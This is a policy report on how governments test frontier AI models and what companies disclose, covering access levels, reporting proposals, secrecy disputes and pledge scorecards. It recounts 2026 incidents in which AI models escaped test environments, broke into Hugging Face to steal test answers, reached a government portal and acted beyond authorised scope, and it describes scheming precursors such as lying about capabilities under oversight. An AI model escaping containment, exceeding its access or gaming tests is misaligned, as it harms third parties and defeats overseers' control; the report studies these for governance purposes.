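| Weak safeguards | Weaknesses that the tester happens to find | Weaknesses that staff, customers and other testers have found |
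| Misuse by customers | Whether a type of misuse is possible | Who has tried it, how often and with what result |
| Incidents | What goes wrong during the tester's own evaluation | What has gone wrong in training, internal use and other tests |
| Models used only internally | Nothing, unless the company offers access | That they exist, what they can do and what staff use them for |
| Coming capabilities | The trend across models already tested | Early results from models still in training |

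Better testing could narrow some of these gaps. UK AISI wrote after its first year that it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a determined attacker might get from a model. Results depend on how testers word their requests, which software tools they connect to the model and whether they can train it further. The company's staff have usually spent longer with the model and know more about what works.

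Some gaps in a government's knowledge would remain however much it tested a model. For example, an ordinary model keeps no record of its conversations with customers, so questioning it won't show that somebody used it for fraud last week. The evidence for that is in the company's logs.

Hidden training data can also make a test result misleading. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2024 that companies can train a model on the same questions that evaluators use. The model may then score well without having the skill the questions are meant to measure, and a tester who can't see the training data may not notice. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which an AI safety institute tests one version of a model and customers get another. The versions can differ without any bad faith. OpenAI gave the US and UK institutes an early version of o1 without all its planned safeguards, and the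 institutes said so in their report.

### Degrees of access

The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations in industry, civil society and academia. It reported that access usually meant sending prompts to a model through an application programming interface (API), the connection software developers use to build products on a model. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

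Black-box access is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because the model's answers are concrete evidence about the system under review. It's also practical, since testers can repeat queries many times and don't need to understand how the model works inside.

UK AISI asks for a helpful-only version of the model alongside the version the company plans to release, so that it can measure capability without interference from safeguards. It also asks to be able to switch other safeguards on and off, which would let it compare the results and work out how much protection each safeguard provides.

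UK AISI also asks for fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the model further on examples they choose. A model that seems poor at a dangerous task might become good at it after a little extra training. This matters most if the company sells fine-tuning to customers or publishes the model's weights, because an attacker could then do that training too.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and access to it can help a tester interpret a failure. The model might have lacked the knowledge, misread the question, or recognised the task as harmful and avoided it. The final answer may look the same in each case, but the implications for safety are very different. Visible reasoning also helps with testing safeguards. When OpenAI let the UK institute read the reasoning of its monitoring models in 2025, the testers could see why the monitors had caught one attack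 and missed another.

Access to the weights is the deepest form of access to the model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that it lets auditors carry out stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and study its internal workings. They can then look for the cause of a behaviour instead of trying one prompt after another, and perhaps predict when it will appear again.

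Companies have good reason to hesitate to share a model's weights, since anyone who steals them has the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call for "mutual privacy", meaning that evaluators should be able to keep their test questions from the company while the company protects its model. UK AISI has asked for guarantees that companies won't log its queries. If the institute ran the weights on its own computers, the company would never see the questions but would have to trust the institute's security.

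Even the model's weights would not give a government most of what is in the right-hand column of the table, such as incident reports, customer logs and plans for the next model. Casper and colleagues therefore describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data, details of how the company deploys the model and the findings of its internal evaluations. This kind of access overlaps with disclosure, because the company is sharing what it knows. UK AISI also asks for some of this information, through regular technical discussions with the company's staff and internal test results, which it can use to check whether its own tests are working properly.

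Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell which of these degrees of access the testers had. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the level and type of access. This omission is serious because a finding of no dangerous capability means much less after a week of queries than after a month with the safeguards off.

### Tests compared with company reports

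The argument for preferring access is that the government doesn't have to take the company's word. A company wants to release its model and look responsible, so it could leave out a bad result or understate it. It may also be honestly mistaken. CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions that OpenAI had apparently missed and so could not have reported. UK AISI similarly argues that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they are independent and can choose which risks to examine.

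A test of a model is much narrower than a company's report on its risks. It covers only the questions the testers thought to ask, about the version they received, in the time they had. Even if they find nothing, the company may have records of many problems. A company report can also cover events that no tester could reproduce, such as a customer's attempt to plan an attack.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of risk information. A test is better evidence of what a model can do than the developer's assurance, but it provides almost no evidence about incidents and misuse. Testing and disclosure also work better together. Testers who have a list of known weaknesses know where to start, which is why Anthropic gave the institutes one in 2025. By testing a few items on the list, they can also get some idea of whether the company has been candid about the rest.

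### Proposals for direct reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper by Noam Kolt and nine colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, sets out in detail what companies could tell governments. Developers would describe current and planned training runs to government bodies only, because this information is commercially sensitive. They would share a second group of facts with other developers and independent experts as well:

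- the results of safety evaluations from before and after release
- incidents, including near misses that caused no harm
- evidence of dangerous capabilities
- safeguards and internal risk management, including cases where procedures failed

Two appendices give examples of the incidents and customer misuse that a tester can't see. The one on cybersecurity suggests that developers report cases in which a model discovered new software vulnerabilities or somebody used it to enter a network without permission. The one on biology includes violations of the company's usage rules among the things to report.

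Kolt and his colleagues acknowledge that companies might refuse to report because a report could expose trade secrets, damage their reputation or become evidence in a lawsuit. A duty to disclose test results could also discourage companies from testing thoroughly, since they wouldn't have to report problems they hadn't found. They suggest legal protection for companies that report, and a rule that developers receive information from others only if they contribute their own. They also propose a kind of bond, which developers would pay on joining and get back gradually if they took part in good faith.

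These incentives work poorly against deliberate omission, because a company loses its bond only if someone discovers that its report is incomplete. The paper's legal version, with penalties and approved auditors, handles this better. Under that version, the recipient should also have secure systems, technical competence, the authority to act and independence. Critics of the White House's closer control over the US institute now doubt that the institute is independent.

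Pistillo and Stix concentrate on timing. They complain that existing promises rarely specify what companies should report or when, and that much of the information comes out only at release or later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but didn't publish its system card until 8 August. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection, but Pistillo and Stix found it unclear when it would do so.

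One proposal is for companies to report "precursory" capabilities, the partial skills behind more dangerous ones, as soon as internal tests reveal them. The analogy is a thief who can't burgle a vault without knowing how to pick locks, and can't pick locks without good hand-eye coordination. The proposal arranges such skills in zones leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. For scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, the early zones include reasoning about itself and about oversight. Later zones include lying about its capabilities and, closer to the red line, lying about its goals while under strong oversight.

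AI safety institutes would receive these reports and pass them to institutes in other countries, with stricter secrecy as a capability approached the red line. Pistillo and Stix argue that companies should find it easier to confide in an institute than in a rival, because an institute doesn't compete with them.

The scheme would give a government months of warning, which ten days of testing before a release can't do. But the early zones are so broad that most advanced models probably already meet them, and an official would learn very little from a report that a model can reason about itself. The proposal is more convincing for the later zones, where there are fewer skills to report and each one matters more. The scheme also depends on companies agreeing on where the zones begin. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues more generally that regulatory requirements on reporting and information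 sharing should probably be "quite specific". The Seoul text instead uses the vague phrase "as appropriate".

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much a government can miss even when it tests a company's models. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the break-in.

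*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some safeguards were reduced, and the test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. Around 9 July the models began breaking out through a previously unknown software flaw. They attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July.

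The US government seems to have heard soon afterward. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited an unnamed person familiar with the situation who said OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement on 21 July. If so, the briefing came within about three days of the discovery. A White House official also told Reuters that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

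It is less clear what the two institutes knew. Neither news report mentions CAISI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had contacted Hugging Face, as well as the maker of the flawed software and the owners of other affected services, but named no government body. CAISI may have heard directly from OpenAI, through the White House or from the news, and the same uncertainty applies to the UK institute. On the middle reading of the information pledge, the briefing to the administration would satisfy the pledge whether or not CAISI attended, because the pledge concerns governments and doesn't require companies to go through an institute.

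OpenAI's announcement cited an evaluation by the UK institute showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved, were increasingly able to carry out long and complex cyber operations. A government had therefore learned of this capability through access, but it could not have learned from the same test that OpenAI's containment was too weak to hold such a model.

A test before release would not necessarily have covered the most capable model involved either. OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. An agreement to test "major new models" before and after release can miss such a model entirely, even though this one helped break into another company's systems.

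OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These signs were risk information, and they existed weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A duty to report them might have helped, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised their importance.

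Independent review had a similar limit. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their published 91-page analysis was longer than OpenAI's own report, but the warnings from previous weeks were outside its scope.

### Other incidents that summer

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Services Australia, an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. It couldn't have reported the event before it knew, so the delay until August was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI then failed to share the information promptly, though this second delay could have lasted anything from days to almost two months, depending on the exact dates. Australia could not have discovered the event by testing the model. The Seoul text is of little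 help to Australia either, because Australia isn't OpenAI's home government and the text has no rule about informing a government whose systems a model has entered.

The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, in which three of its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April. The public record does not seem to show whether Anthropic told either institute before the announcement. The models included Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, so access to its released models would again have given an incomplete picture.

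The UK AI Security Institute found one incident itself. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents being tested had open internet access and some safety filters disabled, and had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This appears to be the evaluation that led the institute to contact OpenAI on 3 August. The incident is the clearest example of what access can reveal, but the institute found it only because it happened on its own systems.

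Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute concluded more broadly that harm may arise when capable agents go beyond their authorised scope in internal research settings, not only when people misuse released products. If so, the institutes' focus on models nearing release leaves out a growing share of the risk.

Private testers can also hold important information. On 29 July, a misconfigured test by the security firm Irregular let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, where they exploited a real website, according to CyberScoop. To learn about this, a government would need Irregular or OpenAI to tell it.

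### Voluntary access and legal duties

The US government briefly had a legal right to some of the information companies held about their models. Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports on the training of powerful models, who owned and held their weights, and red-team test results. Kolt and his colleagues explain that the requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. The order did not specify exactly what the reports should contain. Pistillo and Stix describe the department's later proposal for quarterly reports and follow-up questions that could go beyond red-team results.

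The department had not finalised that proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the duty never became as detailed as it might have. But it covered the companies' own test results and did not depend on their consent. As far as anyone can tell from NIST's announcements, the testing agreements that remained do not cover those results and do depend on the companies' consent.

Other laws now fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and to send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets its test for high-impact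 capabilities, and to report serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models without undue delay. But Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face intrusion probably fell below the state laws' reporting thresholds, and that these laws require little more than a summary even when they apply.

Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents involving them. They recommend extending the White House's voluntary framework to models that a company has begun to use internally, and setting standard rules for what an incident report contains, who receives it and by when. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 (*AI safety and ARIA governance*) to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether he considered them adequate.

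Covino and colleagues also suggest questions for Congress to ask the whole industry. These include how often in the past year a company's internal models acted outside their authorised limits, for example by escaping a test environment or using credentials nobody had given them, and how many of those events the company disclosed to any government body.

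## What was said publicly and what was withheld

Congress can ask the companies such questions directly, but the public has to rely on what companies, institutes and journalists write about government testing. Their accounts often differ, even about the same test.

### The same tests in different accounts

A full account of a government test would include the tester's name, the dates, the access given, the findings, and the company's response. The table lists who made each of these details public for four models, as far as the public record shows.

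| Model | Tester | Dates of the test | Kind of access | Findings | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (2024) | Anthropic and the institutes | Institutes, only as a "limited period" | Institutes, in part | Institutes | Nobody |
| o1 (2024) | OpenAI and the institutes | Institutes, only as a "limited period" | Institutes, in part | Institutes | Nobody |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Google, months after release | Google, only that it was after release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
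| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | OpenAI and the US institute | OpenAI, by month | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 system card that the institutes had tested "a version" of o1. This was accurate but left out that the version was unfinished, which the institutes' report made clear. Someone who read only the system card could easily have assumed that the institutes had tested the product on sale.

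In 2025 OpenAI itself disclosed the details of the ChatGPT Agent tests, including the fixes it made. No account of the 2024 tests had covered fixes.

Google disclosed the least. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any account of safety testing, so readers had no report to check for any mention of an outside tester.

System cards had become more informative by mid-2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. Neither card lists any from the US institute. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British testers have been better at finding weaknesses. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. The US institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the company to take it offline, which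 may have been too late for the results to be included in the card. Its testers may also have focused on capabilities, or done classified work that the company couldn't publish.

Journalists have tended to make the arrangements sound more definite than the institutes did. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had "worked with" the UK institute to test their most advanced models. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported this as a claim by the institute that the companies had "come forward". That sounds as if they had volunteered, but the dispute earlier that year suggests some needed persuading.

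Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) similarly reported that the three companies would "hand over" new models before deploying them. NIST had written only that its agreements "enable government evaluation" of unreleased models. "Hand over" suggests that the government receives a copy of the weights, but NIST's wording would also fit an arrangement in which the company keeps the model on its own computers and lets testers send it requests.

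In its November 2026 report, the Associated Press wrote that leading companies under Biden had voluntarily agreed to promote safe development by "sharing details" with the newly created US institute. This seems to merge the White House commitments, which the companies made before the institute existed, with the August 2024 agreements, in which two of them gave it access to models. A reader would reasonably conclude that the companies had promised the institute their own information, but neither the commitments nor NIST's announcement supports that.

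### What remains undisclosed

Even someone who had read every system card, institute report and news story would be missing most of the following:

- The text of the US agreements. In 2024 a NIST spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency was not sharing the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities". The renegotiated versions and the agreements of May 2026 are also unpublished.
- The full list of tested models. Neither institute has published one, although both have given totals.
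- The length of access. A "limited period" could mean three days or three weeks, which makes a big difference to how much a finding of no serious risk is worth.
- Most of the results, including the UK institute's biology findings on Claude and o1.
- What the companies changed, apart from the examples in their own accounts of September 2025.

The Commerce Department published a page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, but Reuters found it missing on 11 May. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. The Hindustan Times later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had told the institute to remove the announcement while they completed the June executive order. NIST's site carries the text, so the removal was either temporary or limited to the department's copy. The announcement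 contained no contract terms or test results, so it is very unlikely to have been removed to protect trade secrets.

The US institute has completed far more evaluations than it has published. NIST said in May 2026 that the institute had completed more than 40, but there seems to be no official count of how many it has published. The clearest examples of published pre-release evaluations of American models are the two joint reports from 2024. Even if the institute had published ten evaluations in all, about three quarters would remain unpublished.

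Some of that is unavoidable, because the 40 include models that "remain unreleased", according to NIST, and naming those models could reveal the companies' plans. But this can't explain why there is no list of the tested models already on sale.

The gap between what the government and the public learn from the tests has probably grown since June 2026, when White House officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments. According to the Hindustan Times, the institute kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The newspaper added that the institute had been able to share findings with outside researchers because it was a civilian agency, and that analysts thought this unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

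The companies don't seem to have asked for this silence. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI and others had talked to officials about preserving the institute's power, and the AP reported that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

Anyone can request unpublished US agency documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but no release of the 2024 memoranda under the act seems to be public. NIST would have an obvious ground for refusing a request, because FOIA exempts confidential commercial information. The best-documented request in this area concerns a different document, the White House's testing framework.

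### The secret White House framework

The White House announced in August 2026 that it had finished its framework for voluntary reviews of new models, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share its details only with participating companies. Trump's June order classifies the process for measuring models' hacking abilities but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework as a whole.

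In September CBS News reported that the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. The public knows about OpenAI's submission of Astra because Altman chose to mention it.

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, tried to get the framework through FOIA. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), dated 7 August, asked for the complete text, the names of the companies involved, the legal authority behind the framework, and records on GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The group sued four agencies on 1 September, as it recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

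The government answered on 30 October by refusing to release anything. The most detailed account comes from a little-known news site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and points out that it came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government found 30 records, with 60 pages in total, and described them in an index:

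- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect internal and presidential communications.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security dates from 24 May. The government cited the privileges alone. It offered this draft as the record covering the framework's legal authority.
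- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September. They identify "trusted partners" that could receive a model before its public release. Here the government cited national security, the 2015 law and confidential commercial information.

The index reveals that, five weeks before the written framework was finished, officials were already telling companies which partners could have early access. The framework is only seven pages long, which might be enough for the main terms but probably leaves a good deal to the officials' judgment or to other documents.

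The government claimed that the messages about trusted partners contained confidential commercial information, because the names came from companies' customer lists. It also withheld the framework, but did not claim that those rules contained trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

That leaves national security as the main substantive reason. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the framework may well describe parts of the classified process for testing hacking abilities. An agency would normally black out those passages and release the rest, but the government said it could not reasonably separate out any part of the 60 pages that it could release. That seems doubtful for every line of a set of rules for voluntary participation, but only a court that has read the document could settle this. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the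 documents it reviewed in early November.

The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. Cairncross, whose office refused the request, lost his job in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor, Kirsten Davies, could decide differently, and Democrats can press the issue when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

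### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

Officials and companies have three main reasons for confidentiality: security, trade secrets and the need to keep voluntary participants willing to take part. Each justifies withholding some information, but much less than the two governments have withheld.

The most serious argument for withholding information is security. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework is really about giving the US government a head start on what is coming. That knowledge could be valuable for attacking and defending computer systems, so a government would want to keep it private anyway. This is a good reason to withhold test questions, detailed results and unfixed weaknesses, because anyone who knew which attack had worked could repeat it.

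An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a government tested a released model for two weeks in May with its safeguards off. The institutes named the models in 2024 and described some of the access they had, and there is no known case of harm from these disclosures.

The framework's critics mostly accept the narrower form of the security argument. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an essay reprinted from the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees that evaluators shouldn't reveal anything that would help someone carry out a cyber-attack. It argues that targeted restrictions would prevent such disclosures, and that the government could safely publish its evaluation criteria and its definition of a "covered model".

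Whether to publish the definition of a covered model is a harder question than the essay allows. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that whether the framework covers a model depends on a classified benchmark that the government will develop. Publishing the exact threshold could reveal part of the test, and a developer could aim to score just below it. The government could still describe in general terms which abilities bring a model under the framework. Without such a description, as The Next Web argued, companies face a de facto gate that they can't publicly evaluate or challenge.

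Trade secrets deserve protection mainly before release, when a model's name or launch date might help a competitor. Jenner & Block considers the confidentiality and intellectual property protections in the June order critical for developers that want to keep their models from spreading further. After release, the developer has already announced the name and date. The form of access is not very sensitive either, since Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily described the access they had given in September 2025, including the unreleased versions and internal documents they had shared.

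"Commercial sensitivities" is therefore a weak reason for withholding the whole text of the 2024 memoranda. NIST could remove any clauses about the security of a company's systems or who pays if a model leaks. A competitor would seem to gain little from knowing the definition of a "major" model, the minimum testing period or the procedure after an alarming result, if the memoranda cover these at all. Secrecy about the trusted partners is easier to justify, because a customer list is a normal business secret, but the government could still publish the number of partners and how it chooses them.

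The third argument is that companies might stop cooperating if the institutes published too much. Both institutes depend on voluntary access, so this is a real danger.

The 2024 reports provide some evidence about how large the danger is. The institutes reported that old jailbreaks still defeated Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic gave them more access the next year. OpenAI also kept working with them, and later lobbied on behalf of the US institute. But the results were not very damaging, because neither model looked much worse than its competitors. A company whose model had done much worse might have been less patient. It is sensible for an institute to agree in advance which results it will publish and to give the company time to fix the problems the institute finds.

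Dates, model names and the form of access don't reflect badly on a model, so publishing them should rarely discourage a company from giving access. The exception is a complete list of tested models, which would also reveal the releases that a company had kept from the institute. Companies may dislike this, but the House of Commons committee asked the British government for something close to it in 2024. Disclosing that a company refused a test may embarrass it, but would not reveal a trade secret or create a security risk.

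Secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies the White House had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to join. Most open-source developers had not been briefed, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Critics in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

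Protect Democracy raised the concern that companies' political donations could affect how the government treats them, but no public evidence shows that this has happened. The Cato essay argues more generally that outsiders can suspect favouritism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. Published criteria would give a company that felt mistreated something to cite, though they would not end such suspicions.

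The same administration has published a comparable document, the White House Accord on outside auditors. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that making the text public could allow the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to punish companies that break their word. Publishing a voluntary promise can therefore give it some legal force. If a company broke a confidential agreement with the US institute, customers and investors would have no way of knowing that it had promised anything different.

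## How the companies score against the pledges

Much about the tests is confidential, so anyone grading the companies has to rely largely on what the companies publish about themselves. The most thorough attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They credited only two of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments, OpenAI and Anthropic, with sharing information with a government. But both earned the point by letting the US institute test their models, and the study contains no evidence of what else they told the institute.

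### How the study works

Wang and her colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting a passage from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents available by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the passage describes, and 0 otherwise. Wang's team excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let each company control its score through what it chose to publish.

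A zero therefore doesn't show that a company broke a promise. Apart from commitment 6, on public reporting, the companies did not promise to publish anything about how they kept their pledges. A company could have briefed the White House every month and still scored zero for sharing information with government. The authors acknowledge this and add that some companies may not be free to reveal what they have shared.

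Two of the authors scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four authors then settled the rest by discussion. Two people tossing a coin for each score would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, though the authors describe it as substantial. They attribute many of the differences to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which suggests that two honest companies could also read the same commitment differently.

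OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was a little over 50%. Some figures differ between the full study and the shorter conference version, so small gaps between companies mean little. Anthropic, for example, gets 83% in the text of one and 80% in the other.

Four of the 30 indicators belong to commitment 2, the information pledge:

| Indicator | Companies that scored, out of 16 |
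|---|---|
| Joining a forum on standards and best practices | 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 7 in the full study, 9 in the conference version |
| Joining a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Sharing information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies scored on the first indicator because they belonged to the US institute's consortium, which NIST had set up. The four indicators count equally, so Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft scored 75% on the information pledge with no evidence that they had told a government anything.

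### Why access counted as sharing

According to the appendix to the full study, a company could score on sharing with government only if it shared non-public information about trust and safety risks, the capabilities of AI systems or attempts to get around their safeguards. It had to share the information mainly for safety and through a "sustained and proactive mechanism". Testimony to the Senate did not count because the companies had not initiated it and it was not ongoing.

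The memoranda with the US institute fit the conditions on purpose and duration well, but the condition on content is a problem. The justification given for both companies is that they provide the institute with new models before and after release, based on NIST's announcement of August 2024. An unreleased model is not public, but any risk information the institute gets from it comes from the institute's own tests. The justification also relies on the permission to test, although the institutes' two joint reports from late 2024 would have shown that tests had taken place.

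There is a reasonable case for lenient scoring. The White House never defined information sharing, and where commitments were especially vague, the scoring rules gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard. A government that has tested a model knows more about its risks than before, and it could not have learned this before release without the company's cooperation.

The paper was stricter with other companies. It did not count membership of the NIST consortium as sharing with government, because it found no evidence that companies passed on non-public information there. It also gave Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI no credit for selling services to the federal government, partly because there was no public account of what they provided as part of those sales. The same objection applies to the memoranda, which NIST has kept confidential. If the paper had required evidence of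 what OpenAI and Anthropic told the institute, no company would have scored.

Meta argued that it had kept the information pledge (commitment 2) by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers rightly rejected this argument and gave Meta credit under public reporting (commitment 6) instead. If publication were enough, commitment 2 would add almost nothing to commitment 6.

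### Why Google scored zero

Google scored zero, even though the UK institute named Google DeepMind in November 2024 among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. The White House commitment refers to "governments" without limiting the term to the US government, so access for the UK should count as much as access for the US.

According to the full study, Google described no specific, sustained way of sharing information with government. It mentioned conferences and other meetings but did not make clear whether it shared anything there that wasn't already public. The study's entry on Google relies only on the company's own page about how it fulfills the commitments, and doesn't mention the UK institute.

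Google is partly to blame for not earning this point, since it could have published a short account of its work with the institute. But the rule about company documents was also applied unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points based on an announcement by a US government agency. If a statement by a British government body had counted in the same way, Google would have had a good claim to the point.

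Google's claim would still have been weaker than the other two because the UK institute had published no agreement with it, making it harder to show that the access was "sustained" and not a single test. Even so, a scorer who accepts access as sharing should probably have counted three companies instead of two.

### How the result changes with the reading

The figure of two companies out of 16 (12.5%) doesn't match any of the three readings of the information pledge very well. On the weak reading, joining a forum is enough, so all 16 companies kept the pledge. The number falls to seven if the forum must exchange information about risks, a requirement that goes beyond what the companies accepted.

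The middle reading requires a company to give a government risk information that isn't public. By the end of 2024, two companies had done this, or three if Google is included, provided that giving a government access to a model counts as sharing information. But a promise to share information more naturally means telling the government what the company knows, and on that interpretation the study provides no evidence that any company had kept it.

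No company had demonstrably met the strong reading by then either, because there is no public evidence that any had handed over its own results before a release.

Under the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, the US government may have received risk information in 2024 that the scorers could not see. There seems to be no public record of which companies reported what. It is also not clear that a company keeps a voluntary promise by reporting what it has to, although the government would be just as well informed.

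Since the study's cutoff, OpenAI and Anthropic have described internal material that they gave to government testers, which improves the evidence. A scorer using the middle reading in late 2026 could still credit both companies, but now for information they had handed over. Under the strong reading, Anthropic has the better claim, though only for some weaknesses in its safeguards.

### Other scorecards

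Two earlier reviews marked the first anniversary of the White House commitments in July 2024. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and her colleagues' summary, the magazine found that companies had adopted technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but it found less evidence of information sharing. NIST did not announce its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August, so a scorer using Wang's criteria in July would have had no US memoranda to credit.

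Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as "patchy". Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies' safety work, said that most were technically meeting most of the commitments, but that implementation was often weak. Grant Fergusson of EPIC said that when a company claims to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders don't know exactly what it tested for or what it found. Transformer did not examine sharing with governments, but the problem Fergusson raised applies to government tests too.

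Scorers can also disagree about the same company. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting faults, excluded problems with its models. Wang and her colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment because, in their view, it had expanded the bounty to include model issues. Scorers are likely to disagree even more about confidential agreements than about a bounty with public rules.

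The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader and more recent, and it covers nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI and two companies from outside the United States, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The grades combine risk assessment with subjects such as governance and transparency. They do not certify how safely any particular model performs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

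OpenAI led the index's risk assessment category, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". This part of the index is the most relevant to government access, but external testers can be private firms and nonprofits as well as government institutes. A company could also work with many testers while telling each very little.

The overall grades don't closely track government access either. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth although it had no announced agreement with the US institute, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh soon after signing one. The index could still be accurate, since an agreement to allow tests doesn't improve a company's other safety work. But a high grade is poor evidence that a company has kept its promises to governments.

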